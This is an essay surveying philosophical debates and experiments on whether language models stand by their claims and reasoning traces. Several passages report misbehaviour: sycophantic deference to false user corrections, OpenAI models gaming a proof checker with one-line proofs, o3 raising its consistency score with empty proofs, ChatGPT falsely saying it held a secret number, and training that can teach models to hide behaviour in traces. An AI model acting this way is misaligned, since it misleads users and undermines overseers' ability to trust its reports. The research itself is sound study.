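The idea of a continuing standpoint comes from Immanuel Kant, who held that the words "I think" must be able to accompany all of a person's representations. Rousse takes this to mean that experiences can count as evidence for or against a claim only if a single subject can bring them together. If one person sees the window close and another sees it open ten minutes later, neither has to change their mind unless they talk, because neither has both pieces of evidence.

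Rousse thinks that current language models clearly fail to meet these requirements. Most of what they represent is fixed during training, and whatever they pick up in one conversation is gone by the next. They are also "extraordinarily easy to push around conversationally", often giving up a correct answer as soon as a user objects. A model that replies "You are right, I was mistaken" has given a suitable reply, but in Rousse's view this is not the same as withdrawing a claim because it turned out to be false.

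It is also unclear who would hold the commitment. Developers run many copies of a model at once, retrain them and sometimes go back to an earlier version. If 4 of 16 copies answer that Nadia has 18 rolls left and the other 12 answer that she has 13, no copy has contradicted itself, but it is hard to say what the model as a whole has claimed.

Some of these failures come from the surrounding software more than from the network. GPT-6 Astra did much better at the ARC-AGI-3 games when the software kept its earlier reasoning, and a developer could also store a model's claims from one conversation to the next. Rousse would accept this only as a start. The system would also have to treat the stored claims as positions it had taken and might have to defend, and resolve conflicts between them because it wants to get things right. Otherwise it could settle a contradiction in whichever way was convenient.

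### Text without an audience

It is harder to hold a model to its trace than to its answer, because users of the leading models see only a summary of the trace. When another model writes that summary, users read reasons written by a model that didn't produce the answer. Some software also discards the trace after the model has answered. If the user then asks why the answer is 18, the model has to reconstruct its reasons.

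So no user can keep score of a trace as Ben did for Ana. That leaves open whether the trace commits the model to anything, since people also reason in private and throw away their notes. A mathematician who throws away her rough work still has to defend the theorem, and she can, because she remembers the steps or can work them out again. Much of her rough work never committed her to anything. Someone who writes "suppose that $x$ is even" hasn't claimed that $x$ is even, and many lines in a trace are guesses of this kind.

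The model may keep score of its own trace. When it writes 46 and later "that's 48, not 46", it seems to do what Ana did when she took back "red". The comparison holds only if the mistake prompted the correction, which researchers can test by planting errors in the trace and checking whether the model corrects them.

The developers could also keep score, but they have a reason not to correct the traces they read, because penalising bad behaviour in a trace during training can teach a model to hide it. A false line in a trace may therefore, by design, draw no objection from anyone. If commitments depend on other people's corrections, the critics have a stronger case about traces than about answers.

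### Does reasoning require commitments?

The critics' first premise implies that whether a system is reasoning depends partly on its place in a community. If two systems carried out the same steps but only one was accountable to others, only that one would be reasoning. Followers of Brandom can accept this. They think that writing "therefore" counts as drawing an inference only if others can hold the writer to it, just as pushing a piece of wood across a board counts as a chess move only if someone is playing chess.

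The alternative is to treat reasoning as a process, and being answerable for what one says as a further status that some reasoners have. In discussing the taking condition, *How LLMs Might Think* (2026) distinguishes having a rule from the normative assessment of it, since an incorrect inference is still an inference. This makes the alternative attractive but doesn't refute the critics, who also count bad inferences as inferences and would add that only someone bound by a norm can break it.

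The disagreement is clearer with animals. Rousse describes a cat that associates the sound of a tin opener with food. Rousse doesn't count the cat as judging that food is on the way, because it can't ask whether the sound is good evidence. Someone who thinks a dog makes an inference when it hears the door and fetches a ball will probably reject the premise that judging requires this ability, and further facts about the dog seem unlikely to change their mind.

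### Brains, rewards and rules

Brains are causal systems too, and everything a person has said or done also fits many rules. Examining the neurons would only reveal more regularities. The critics can agree, since they don't think rule-following is something inside the head. Sambrotta's earlier paper takes its title from Wittgenstein's remark that if God had looked into our minds, he couldn't have seen there whom we were speaking of. It concludes that following a rule doesn't depend on inner representations of any kind.

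But if what happens inside a person doesn't matter, the fact that a network computes probabilities shouldn't disqualify it either. The critics are right that behaving regularly is not enough to count as following a norm. However, to show that models do nothing more, they have to rely on how people train and treat the models. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) criticizes a wider group of arguments meant to debunk the idea that language models have minds.

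Sambrotta's description of training fits its first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards instead rewards correct answers, however untypical the text is. Statistics about which words follow which don't determine that 18 is correct and 13 isn't. Someone chose the problem and the standard for a correct answer, and training changed the model to meet that standard.

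Critics can reply that a reward is not a real sanction. Sambrotta argued in 2023 that people can't hold machines responsible because machines can't appreciate punishment or reward. That seems to demand too much. Sambrotta explains sanctions by their effects, which are to deter people and help them adjust their behaviour to one another. Reinforcement learning changes a model's behaviour whether or not the model can suffer.

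*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) makes the better objection that reward signals only superficially resemble giving reasons. A teacher who says "you forgot to carry the one" identifies the pupil's mistake, which a reward of zero does not do. Since the reward depends on the final answer, such training at most holds a model to its answers, not to the steps it took to reach them.

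Arai and Tsugawa (2024) also draw on Brandom but are less sceptical. In *Do Large Language Models Defend Inferentialist Semantics?*, they argue that inferentialism, the view that a claim's meaning lies in its role in inference, is a good framework for language models, and they see a normative element in training on human feedback. How much this helps depends on whether raters reward good inferences or something else, such as a polite tone, which teaches the model nothing about which claims follow from which.

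### Standing without feeling

Sambrotta also discusses Brandom's distinction between sapience and sentience. Sapience is the ability to grasp and use claims connected by inference, while sentience is the kind of awareness animals have. Most philosophers in this tradition think sapience requires sentience. Ryan Simonelli's *Sapience without sentience*, published in the *Asian Journal of Philosophy* in April 2026, takes an inferentialist approach to language models. Sambrotta cites it as a proposal that sapience can exist without sentience.

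If Simonelli is right, a model could understand claims without feeling anything. The caring that Haugeland and Smith require would then have to be something other than feeling, such as a stable tendency to look for and correct errors. Rousse reports similar speculation by Eric Schwitzgebel and Peter Railton about systems that handle norms competently without any conscious experience, but thinks such a system still couldn't give a damn. Sambrotta instead replies that models lack both sentience and the capacity to have commitments and entitlements.

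Whether a model can be bound by what it says depends on where commitments come from. One view is that they come from the people who attribute them. Sellars, whom Sambrotta quotes, says that to admit that a being has rights and obligations is "to rehearse an intention" rather than to classify it. A company feels nothing, but its promises bind it because people hold it to them. Perhaps people could likewise make a model answerable by treating it as answerable.

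Attribution isn't enough by itself, though. If villagers hold a statue responsible for a bad harvest, the statue still owes them nothing, because it can't do anything about the harvest or their complaints, whereas a company can pay compensation or change its policy. *Asymmetric Communication* also requires a practice in which each side assesses the other. On its account, models produce candidate moves in the game of reasons and people decide what those moves are worth. Models often point out contradictions in what users write, which looks like keeping score, but a critic will call this imitation too. To resolve the disagreement, both sides need a description of commitment that doesn't assume in advance whether models can make one.

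### Commitment as a testable capacity

Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, argues that a system has a commitment to a goal exactly when it is capable of meta-reflection with respect to that goal, meaning that it can change its strategy to keep doing its best when its constraints change. Constraints are facts about a system that hold back its performance, such as limited memory, too little time or a misleading prompt. A system does its best if it uses the most effective strategy open to anything with the same constraints. Experimenters can test for meta-reflection by adding or removing a constraint and checking whether the system changes its strategy so that it is still doing its best.

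Commitments can then be stronger or weaker. If $B(S)$ is the set of constraints under which system $S$ stops doing its best, then

$$S_1 \text{ is more strongly committed than } S_2 \quad \text{if} \quad B(S_1) \subsetneq B(S_2)$$

In other words, everything that defeats $S_1$ also defeats $S_2$, and something else defeats $S_2$ as well. A vegan who would eat meat only when starving is more committed than one who would also eat it to avoid offending a host. But neither can be ranked against a third who would rather starve than eat meat but would eat it to spare a host embarrassment or for a large enough bribe, because starvation defeats only the first two vegans' commitments and a bribe defeats only the third's.

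Fleig-Goldstein's main example from AI is simple arithmetic. GPT-3 would answer that 3 + 3 is 6, but might apologise and agree if the user said it was 7. GPT-4 kept to 6. Fleig-Goldstein counts the user's false correction as an added constraint, and GPT-4's persistence as a sign of a limited but genuine commitment to rational norms, even though the model acquired it through training by reward. By contrast, many image models asked for a room with no elephant drew an elephant, apologised when the user complained, and drew another.

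A model that never changes its answer would also keep to 6, so such a test needs to include true corrections as well as false ones. A model that wrote 4 × 12 = 46 should change its answer when someone corrects it to 48.

A model may also defer to a false correction for either of two reasons. It may aim at the truth but be too easily misled, or it may aim to please the user and succeed. Fleig-Goldstein has a way to tell such cases apart. Suppose two people eat meat when starving. One thinks it is wrong and would hold out if he had more self-control. The other thinks starvation is a fair exception and would eat the meat even with more self-control. Similarly, if a model stops deferring when it gets more time to check, it was probably aiming at the truth.

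Fleig-Goldstein accepts that, on this proposal, a smart toaster would be committed to toasting if it went and found bread whenever it ran out, and that even a stream that finds its way around obstacles may have a very weak commitment to reaching a basin. Neither would be a responsible agent, because responsible agency takes much stronger commitments to much richer norms. To a follower of Brandom, though, this changes the subject, because a stream stopped by a dam hasn't broken any commitment it made.

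Fleig-Goldstein also agrees with the philosopher Akeel Bilgrami that a commitment is more than a disposition, because it involves being prepared to criticise oneself and do better. Yet meta-reflection, as experimenters would observe it, looks like a complicated disposition. Fleig-Goldstein claims only that meta-reflection and commitment always occur together, not that they are the same thing. The example of the stream makes it hard to accept that any system showing meta-reflection has commitments. The converse, that any system with commitments shows meta-reflection, is convincing, since a system that drops its claims at the slightest pressure can hardly have been committed to them. Such tests are therefore better at showing that a model lacks a commitment than that it has one.

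### What kind of assertion a model makes

If a model isn't fully committed to what it writes, its sentences still look like assertions, and philosophers have several explanations of what they are. Sambrotta reviews four:

| Account | What the model's sentence is | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy assertion | An assertion on behalf of a person or organisation | Often nobody stands behind the content |
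| Proto-assertion | An early stage of assertion, like a young child's | Models may not be on the way to the same thing |
| Make-believe | A prop in a game in which users pretend that someone is asserting | Users rely on the answers in earnest |
| Simulation | Something with the form of an assertion but no commitment | The account must say what a real assertion would add |

The proxy account works well when there is an obvious principal. If a bakery's chatbot tells a customer that 18 rolls are left, the bakery has made that claim and has to put things right if there are none. As Sambrotta points out, the account works badly when somebody asks a general-purpose model for help with homework, because no identifiable person or organisation has taken responsibility for the answer. It works even worse for a raw trace, which the developer doesn't present to users as a statement.

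On the proto-assertion account, which Sambrotta credits to Williams and Bayne, the ability to assert comes in degrees and models have some of it. Sambrotta objects that models haven't learned the norms of inference even in part, because they respond to statistical norms. This objection relies on the same description of training as before, so it is weaker against models trained to get answers right. The comparison with children is limited, because a child who says "red" wrongly will grow up to answer for such claims, and nobody knows whether more training would do the same for a model.

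The make-believe account explains why people so easily talk to a chatbot as if it were a person. But someone who takes medicine on a model's advice isn't pretending to believe it. The user may be pretending only that there is a speaker, while sincerely believing the advice, but then the pretence does little to explain why the user is right or wrong to believe it.

Sambrotta prefers the simulation account and calls the outputs "degenerate speech acts", which have the form of assertions but no agent to undertake the commitment. Whether a simulation falls short of the real thing depends on what it simulates. Simulating a calculation gives a real sum, for example, but simulating a storm doesn't make anything wet. Sambrotta's view requires assertion to be more like the storm in this respect, and Brandom's theory supports this only if models can't acquire commitments. *Conversing with a Conversational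 Agent* (2026) argues that conversations with these systems are real. It separates whether the interaction is real from what the participants experience, so a conversation can be real even if the two sides are very unlike each other.

Whether a model can be committed to what it outputs also depends on the theory of meaning. Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye argue in *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* that words get their meaning from speakers' intentions, which models don't have. On that theory, a model's "18" isn't even a failed assertion, so the question of what it commits the model to doesn't arise.

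### Where experiments can help

Much of Rousse's list can be tested experimentally. Researchers can check whether a model keeps to a claim, detects when new evidence conflicts with it, revises it in response to good objections more often than bad ones, and offers reasons that match how it reached the answer. Rousse's complaint that models give in too easily and Fleig-Goldstein's example of GPT-4 standing firm are both claims about how often models give in, so measuring this can show who is closer to the truth about a given model.

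Muhammad (2026), in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, ran a small test of this kind, treating Claude Sonnet's answer to "Should governments ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends?" as a set of commitments. One probe pushed the model towards morally loaded words. In another, Muhammad told it to assume a research finding that conflicted with one of its optimistic premises. The model remained coherent and could discuss revising its view, but it didn't clearly acknowledge withdrawing its earlier claims. The test covered only one answer, and deciding what counts as acknowledging a withdrawal takes judgement, so it is more useful as a template for larger tests than as evidence.

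Other disputes would remain even if a model scored perfectly on such tests. No experiment on a model can show whether caring about the truth has to involve feeling, whether something that can't suffer can be sanctioned, or whether a solitary thinker could have commitments. The answers depend on what we choose to mean by "caring", "sanction" and "commitment". Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, similarly trace the wider disputes about these systems to disagreements about the nature of language and cognition.

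Leighton's *Do LLMs Speak?* suggests a way to make progress without settling those disagreements. It distinguishes responsiveness to norms (adjusting and repairing what one says to keep a conversation working) from ownership of norms (treating one's claims as commitments that others can hold one accountable for). Leighton thinks that models already have the first but not the second, and that a theory should add further requirements only where they serve some purpose.

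Whether ownership is needed depends on the purpose. It matters to a customer who has lost money through a chatbot's false promise, because someone has to pay. Responsiveness is enough for a mathematician who wants to know whether a model will drop a lemma once it meets a counterexample. The critics infer a lack of reasoning from a lack of ownership, and they need a separate reason for that inference. If a model reliably withdrew false steps along with whatever depended on them, and kept true steps under pressure, the critics could still say that it owed nobody anything, but they would find it much harder to explain what was missing from its reasoning.

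## Tests of whether models stand by their own reasoning

Suppose a model works out that Nadia has 18 rolls left. Researchers can test whether it stands by this answer. If it does, it should give the same number when asked again in another conversation, accept that she can fill an order for 17, and notice the conflict if it later writes that she has 13 left. It should also give up the 18 when someone finds a mistake in the working, but not when someone merely insists that it is wrong.

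### Steps that a model writes and then rejects

In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Konstantine Arkoudas and Serafim Batzoglou tested whether models make the same judgement in two settings. Their benchmark, ProofGrid, has 15 tasks in which 24 models write, check, repair or complete proofs. The formulas use symbols with no set meaning, such as A15, so subject knowledge helps little. A program checks each proof, ignores minor notation errors and finds the first real error.

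In one task, models have to prove 300 conclusions. Each step of a proof states a formula and names at most five earlier formulas it should follow from, and a program checks whether it does. The limit of five is there because OpenAI's models had tried to write one-line proofs saying the goal followed from all the premises.

In one of its proofs, GPT-5.2 established "A16 or A15" and then concluded A15. When the researchers showed GPT-5.2 this step alone, it identified the step as invalid and gave a counterexample in which A16 is true and A15 is false. Gemini 3.1 concluded A4 from A10 and "if A4 then A10". The error may come from confusing this premise with the previous one, which would have supported the step, but many of Gemini's other errors have no such explanation.

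Arkoudas and Batzoglou repeated this with nine of the strongest models. They picked one invalid step from each proof that contained any, and asked the model that had written it whether the conclusion followed. The models rejected all of these steps, and on average rated the question between trivial and easy. They also gave suitable counterexamples, which suggests they weren't just calling every step invalid.

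To measure such conflicts, the researchers define an Epistemic Stability Index. It compares two sets of a model's answers and starts from $f$, the share of answers in one set that conflict with an answer in the other. Here $f$ is the share of proofs containing a step that the model rejects when it sees the step alone. Then

$$\text{ESI} = 1 - \frac{\log(1 + 5f)}{\log 6}$$

The index is 1 if there are no conflicts and 0 if every proof has one. The constant 5 is a chosen value that makes the first few conflicts lower the index sharply. If a model writes ten proofs and two contain a step it rejects, $f$ is 0.2 and the index is 1 − log 2/log 6, or about 0.61, although eight of the ten proofs have no conflict.

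| Model | Proofs with a rejected step, of 300 | Share | ESI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 54% | 0.27 |
| GPT-5 | 160 | 53% | 0.27 |
| GPT-5.1 | 122 | 41% | 0.38 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 114 | 38% | 0.41 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 91 | 30% | 0.48 |
| Grok-4 | 82 | 27% | 0.52 |
| o3 | 79 | 26% | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61 | 20% | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.2 | 58 | 19% | 0.62 |

GPT-5.2's proofs conflict with the model's own judgements 19% of the time. The paper puts the chance at nearly 40% because it treats the index as a probability. Of the five models with an index below 0.5, only Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 contradict themselves in most of their proofs, though the paper says that any model below 0.5 does. The true share of conflicts may be higher than these results show, because the researchers didn't ask the models about their valid steps, and models sometimes reject valid reasoning. In ProofGrid's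 proof-checking task, GPT-5.2 found fault with 12% of the correct proofs.

Arkoudas and Batzoglou conclude that the models "know locally" but "forget globally". By their estimate, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 1,659 invalid steps, about 18 for each of its 91 faulty proofs. GPT-5.2 wrote 138, or between two and three per faulty proof. The errors are too concentrated to be random slips like those that can ruin a long solution to Tower of Hanoi, which would be spread more evenly. Perhaps Opus lost track of the argument in some proofs and then wrote whatever steps would lead to the required conclusion, though it may also have repeated a single mistake many times.

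The conflicts mean that a model can find many of its own errors if software shows it the steps one at a time. But the experiment didn't test whether the models would withdraw anything. The researchers asked about each step without showing the rest of the proof, so no model had to acknowledge that it had written the step or that the proof now failed.

A model can also raise its index by returning an empty proof, because an empty proof contains no steps to reject. o3 often did this, once with a note that the problem was too complex. It solved only 22% of these problems, yet its index is higher than those of six of the other eight models.

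### Consistency by saying nothing

Mohammad and Hasan (2026), in *Coherence Under Commitment*, address this problem directly. They give a model some premises and ask whether a statement follows from them, and then whether its negation follows. Let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities that the model answers yes to these two questions. Consistent premises can't support both, so the model contradicts itself to the extent that $p + q$ exceeds 1:

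$$v = \max(0,\; p + q - 1)$$

A model can keep $v$ at zero by answering no to everything. To detect this, they also report the sum itself, $c = p + q$, which they call the commitment score. These invented figures are for a statement that does follow from the premises:

| The model endorses | $p$ | $q$ | Commitment $c$ | Contradiction $v$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The statement only | 0.98 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0 |
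| Both | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1.70 | 0.70 |
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0 |

Judged by contradictions alone, the model in the bottom row is as good as the one in the top row. Mohammad and Hasan ran the test on 204 problems from FOLIO, a collection of logic problems in everyday English. They counted an answer as definite if the model gave one side a probability of at least 0.6 and favoured it by at least 0.1:

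| Model | Average commitment | Problems with a contradiction | Definite answers | Definite answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 1.70 | 100% | 79.4% | 34.6% |
| Phi-2 | 1.16 | 78.9% | 41.7% | 56.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.67 | 46.1% | 30.9% | 50.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.12 | 6.4% | 7.4% | 80.0% |

Qwen2.5-3B contradicted itself least, but it gave a definite answer to only about 15 problems. Withholding judgement is correct for 62 of the 204 problems, because their premises don't settle the question. But Qwen2.5-3B withheld judgement more than 90% of the time on both the settled and the unsettled problems, so it wasn't identifying those 62.

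A higher commitment score is not always better. A perfect reasoner would score 1 on the 142 decided problems and 0 on the other 62, for an average of about 0.70. Qwen2.5-1.5B comes very close to this average even though it contradicts itself on almost half the problems, because its scores are too high on some problems and too low on others. Part of the trade-off that Mohammad and Hasan report between commitment and contradiction is also arithmetic, since the two measures differ by exactly 1 whenever commitment is above 1.

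The models tested were all small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and had to answer yes or no without deliberation. The results therefore provide little evidence about reasoning models, but they are a good reason for any report of a model's consistency to include how often it takes a position.

### Obligatory, therefore permitted

Testing whether a model accepts what follows from a claim requires some agreement about what follows. Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025), in *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, include two inferences that are equivalent in standard logic. One goes from "this is obligatory" to "this is permitted". The other goes from "this is not permitted" to "this is not obligatory". Anyone who accepts one should accept the other, but the models often didn't. The table shows how often they accepted each inference, in per cent, when they answered at once and when the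 prompt told them to think step by step:

| Model | Obligatory, so permitted | Not permitted, so not obligatory | First inference, with steps | Second inference, with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57 | 100 | 78 | 78 |
| GPT-4o mini | 38 | 82 | 18 | 90 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82 | 100 | 80 | 100 |
| Phi-4 | 68 | 93 | 67 | 70 |

Writing out steps closed the gap for GPT-4o, but about half of the change came from the model rejecting the second inference more often. Those extra rejections meant it treated the two inferences more alike but was less often correct. For GPT-4o mini, writing out steps widened the gap from 43 points to 72.

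The wording explains some of GPT-4o's drop. In one example, "You can choose to take care of your health" is supposed to follow from "You must take care of your health". GPT-4o rejected the inference, reasoning that having a choice makes something optional, which is how most people would understand the sentence. But "can choose to" is one of five phrases the benchmark uses for permission. If it uses all five equally often, this phrase accounts for at most 20 of the 43 points that GPT-4o lost.

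In other cases the logic itself is in dispute. By the standard rules, "You must post the letter" implies "You must post the letter or burn it", but hardly anyone would accept the second sentence as advice. Ozeki and colleagues follow ordinary judgement and count such inferences as invalid. GPT-4o accepted 60% of them when it answered immediately and none when it wrote out its steps. It would be unfair to call a speaker inconsistent for rejecting a consequence that logicians themselves find paradoxical, so tests of commitment should use undisputed consequences.

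A clearer failing is that the subject matter affected the models' judgements. Across all the inferences of this kind, GPT-4o was right 94% of the time when the sentences agreed with common sense, but only 72% when they conflicted with it, as in "It is not obligatory to care for your children". People show the same bias. None of the models in the study is a reasoning model, so it didn't test whether long deliberation removes the bias.

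### A number that nobody wrote down

Sometimes a language model writes that it has thought of a number for the user to guess. A person who says this must answer every later question according to that number. Whether anything constrains the model's answers in the same way depends on what it wrote and what the software kept.

At each turn of a chat, the software gives the model the visible conversation again. A number that the model wrote only in its reasoning trace is available at the next turn only if the software keeps the trace. Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026), in *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It*, found that practice varies. OpenAI's guidance describes conversations in which the software drops the trace after each turn, although developers can now choose to keep it. Newer Claude models keep earlier traces by default.

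Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, give a proof that the visible conversation is not enough. Suppose the board shows _A_E, the host could have chosen CAKE or GAME, and the player asks for a K. A host with CAKE must say yes and a host with GAME must say no. But a model that sees only the conversation so far, $H$, and the new question, $x$, draws its reply $y$ from

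$$y \sim \pi(\,\cdot \mid H, x)$$

These probabilities are the same whichever word the model "chose", so the choice can't affect the reply.

The proof assumes that the host could have chosen either word. It doesn't apply to a model that always chooses CAKE, or to one whose network derives a word from the exact wording of the opening message. Such a model could reach the same word again at every turn, so it would have a definite secret without storing one. Only an experiment can therefore show whether real models do this.

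Baldelli and colleagues let four open reasoning models host games of Hangman. After four turns they copied the conversation into several branches. In one branch they asked the model to reveal its word. In each of the others they asked whether the word was a particular candidate, using five candidates that all fitted the clues, including the revealed word. A model passed if it said yes to the revealed word and no to the rest. They did the same with a medical exercise, in which the model plays a patient with a hidden illness. These are the percentages of 50 runs that passed:

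| Task | Traces | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-OSS 120B | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hangman | Discarded | 2 | 12 | 4 | 12 |
| Hangman | Kept | 94 | 82 | 94 | 98 |
| Patient | Discarded | 2 | 26 | 12 | 14 |
| Patient | Kept | 66 | 54 | 16 | 82 |

In Hangman, whether the same trained model stayed consistent depended almost entirely on whether the software kept its reasoning trace. The medical results are more mixed. Qwen3 32B often revealed its illness during the conversation, which counts as a failure even if the illness never changed. Without its trace, the smaller GPT-OSS model tended to deny every candidate, while the larger one often confirmed several in Hangman.

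Three of the four models passed at least 92% of the Hangman runs when the software had them keep a private note, usually of under 100 tokens, instead of a full trace. This took about a tenth as much text.

Kocakir and Ugurdag show what the problem looks like to a user. In November 2026 they played five games of Bulls and Cows with ChatGPT's voice mode as host. The host picks a five-digit number with no repeated digits, and after each guess says how many digits are in the right place and how many belong elsewhere. If the number is 12345, the guess 12385 scores 4 and 0, and 45987 scores 0 and 2. A program tracked which of the 27,216 possible numbers still fitted ChatGPT's answers and chose every guess from those.

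In all five games, ChatGPT said that it had picked a number and then contradicted itself between the fourth and seventh turns. In one game, its first six answers cut the possibilities to 6,864, then 810, 167, 20, 2 and finally 1, which was 73685. When the program guessed that number, ChatGPT said that only two digits were in the right place. When asked for its number at the end of each game, ChatGPT gave a number in four games, each time contradicting at least four of its own answers, and said in the fifth that it had forgotten.

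Five games in one language on one account are a small sample. Contradictions also don't prove that the host had no number, because it could have had one and scored the guesses badly. The Hangman experiment avoids this problem because the model only had to say yes or no to a whole word.

A host that never contradicts itself may still have no secret number. Kocakir and Ugurdag simulated a host that answers each guess by drawing a random number from those still possible and scoring the guess against it. It draws again for each new guess, without remembering the previous number. Its answers are always consistent, and its games take 5.92 guesses on average, the same as an honest host's. The player can't tell the two apart, although the host that redraws has no fixed number until its answers leave only one possibility.

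Tests based on contradictions can't confirm that a model had an answer in mind from the start. In a version of Twenty Questions described in *Multi-Turn Puzzles* (2025), the model is supposed to pick a word from a fixed list, and it loses as soon as its answers conflict. The simulated player sometimes guesses words that earlier answers have excluded, to try to make the model contradict itself. A model could still win every game without picking a word, as long as its answers stayed consistent.

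Kocakir and Ugurdag propose that a server draw the number and publish a coded fingerprint of it before the first guess, so that the player can later check the number against it. Ordinary code would do the scoring. This would make the game honest, but the server would keep the commitment and the model would only announce the results.

### Giving way to a reason

Rousse's complaint that models give in too easily is about a different kind of pressure. To test it fairly, let $s$ be the share of wrong answers that a model drops after a sound correction, and $u$ the share of right answers that it drops after an unsound one. The difference

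$$D = s - u$$

measures how well it distinguishes the two. A model that always agrees with the user scores 0, and so does one that never gives way. A model that drops 80% of its wrong answers after sound corrections and 10% of its right answers after unsound ones scores 0.7. Fleig-Goldstein's comparison of GPT-3 and GPT-4 bears only on $u$.

The unsound challenges should also vary. Some should give no reason, such as "Are you sure?", and others should give a bad reason that a model can recognize only by checking it, such as "4 × 12 is 46, because 4 × 10 is 40 and 4 × 2 is 6." A model that resists the first kind but gives in to the second may check arguments carelessly without tending to defer to the user. Experimenters should also run the test with the trace kept and with it discarded, since a model without its trace has less basis for defending its answer.

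Withdrawing a claim also means withdrawing the conclusions that depended on it. Suppose a model has written that 4 × 12 is 46, that Nadia therefore has 16 rolls left, and that she can't fill an order for 17. If it accepts that the product is 48 but still says she can't fill the order, it has corrected the multiplication without revising the conclusion that relied on it.

Muhammad's two probes of a Claude answer show how hard it is to judge, outside arithmetic, whether a model stands by its reasoning. Claude Sonnet had argued that the risks of AI companions call for regulation, not a ban, because adults should be free to choose their relationships and the companions can offer "genuine comfort". In the first probe, Claude had to reconsider its answer in terms such as "manipulative targeting" and "commodification of intimacy". It adopted the terms and called for stronger regulation, but still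 opposed a ban because governments regulate social media and dating apps without banning them. Muhammad objects that if companies manipulate lonely people, the appeal to free choice is a weaker argument than before.

In the second probe, Claude had to assume that long-term studies had found more social withdrawal and worse mental health among users. Claude acknowledged "significant tension" with its earlier claims and said that a ban would become easier to defend. But it kept treating the finding as hypothetical and never said that its claim about comfort had been wrong. Muhammad takes this to mean that Claude described how one would revise a view but didn't revise its own.

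Both responses have a more favourable reading. A change of vocabulary isn't new evidence, so keeping to a conclusion when someone describes the same facts in harsher words could show steadiness. The finding in the second probe was hypothetical, so a conditional answer was appropriate. Something can also give comfort and cause long-term harm, as alcohol does, so Claude didn't clearly have to withdraw its claim. A fair version of the test would need conflicts that a model couldn't reasonably resolve while keeping its original position.

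### Inconsistent people and consistent machines

People fail tests like these too. As Muhammad admits, they forget what they said, miss contradictions and pass off a change of mind as nuance. Arkoudas and Batzoglou say that a competent mathematician would not make the elementary errors they found, which is plausible, but they didn't give the 300 problems to any mathematicians. The figures show that models are inconsistent, but showing that they are more inconsistent than people would require human results on the same tasks.

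Muhammad replies that human lapses occur within a shared practice that can correct them. Other people can remind a speaker next week of what she said today, and she can stick to her correction from then on. A chatbot that starts each conversation afresh can't do this, although storing its claims might reduce the difference, much as keeping the trace turned failure into success in Hangman.

Even a perfect score would not satisfy a critic who follows Brandom. Muhammad quotes Brandom's view that no pattern of moves by a single individual could give that individual's states their place in reasoning. If Brandom is right, no test of a model by itself could show that its states have such a place.

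The host that draws a new number for every guess partly supports this critic, since it shows that a system can answer flawlessly without having settled on anything. But the host's method works only because its number is hidden. When a model writes that 4 × 12 is 48 and the software keeps the line, both the model and anyone else can compare its later answers with what it wrote.
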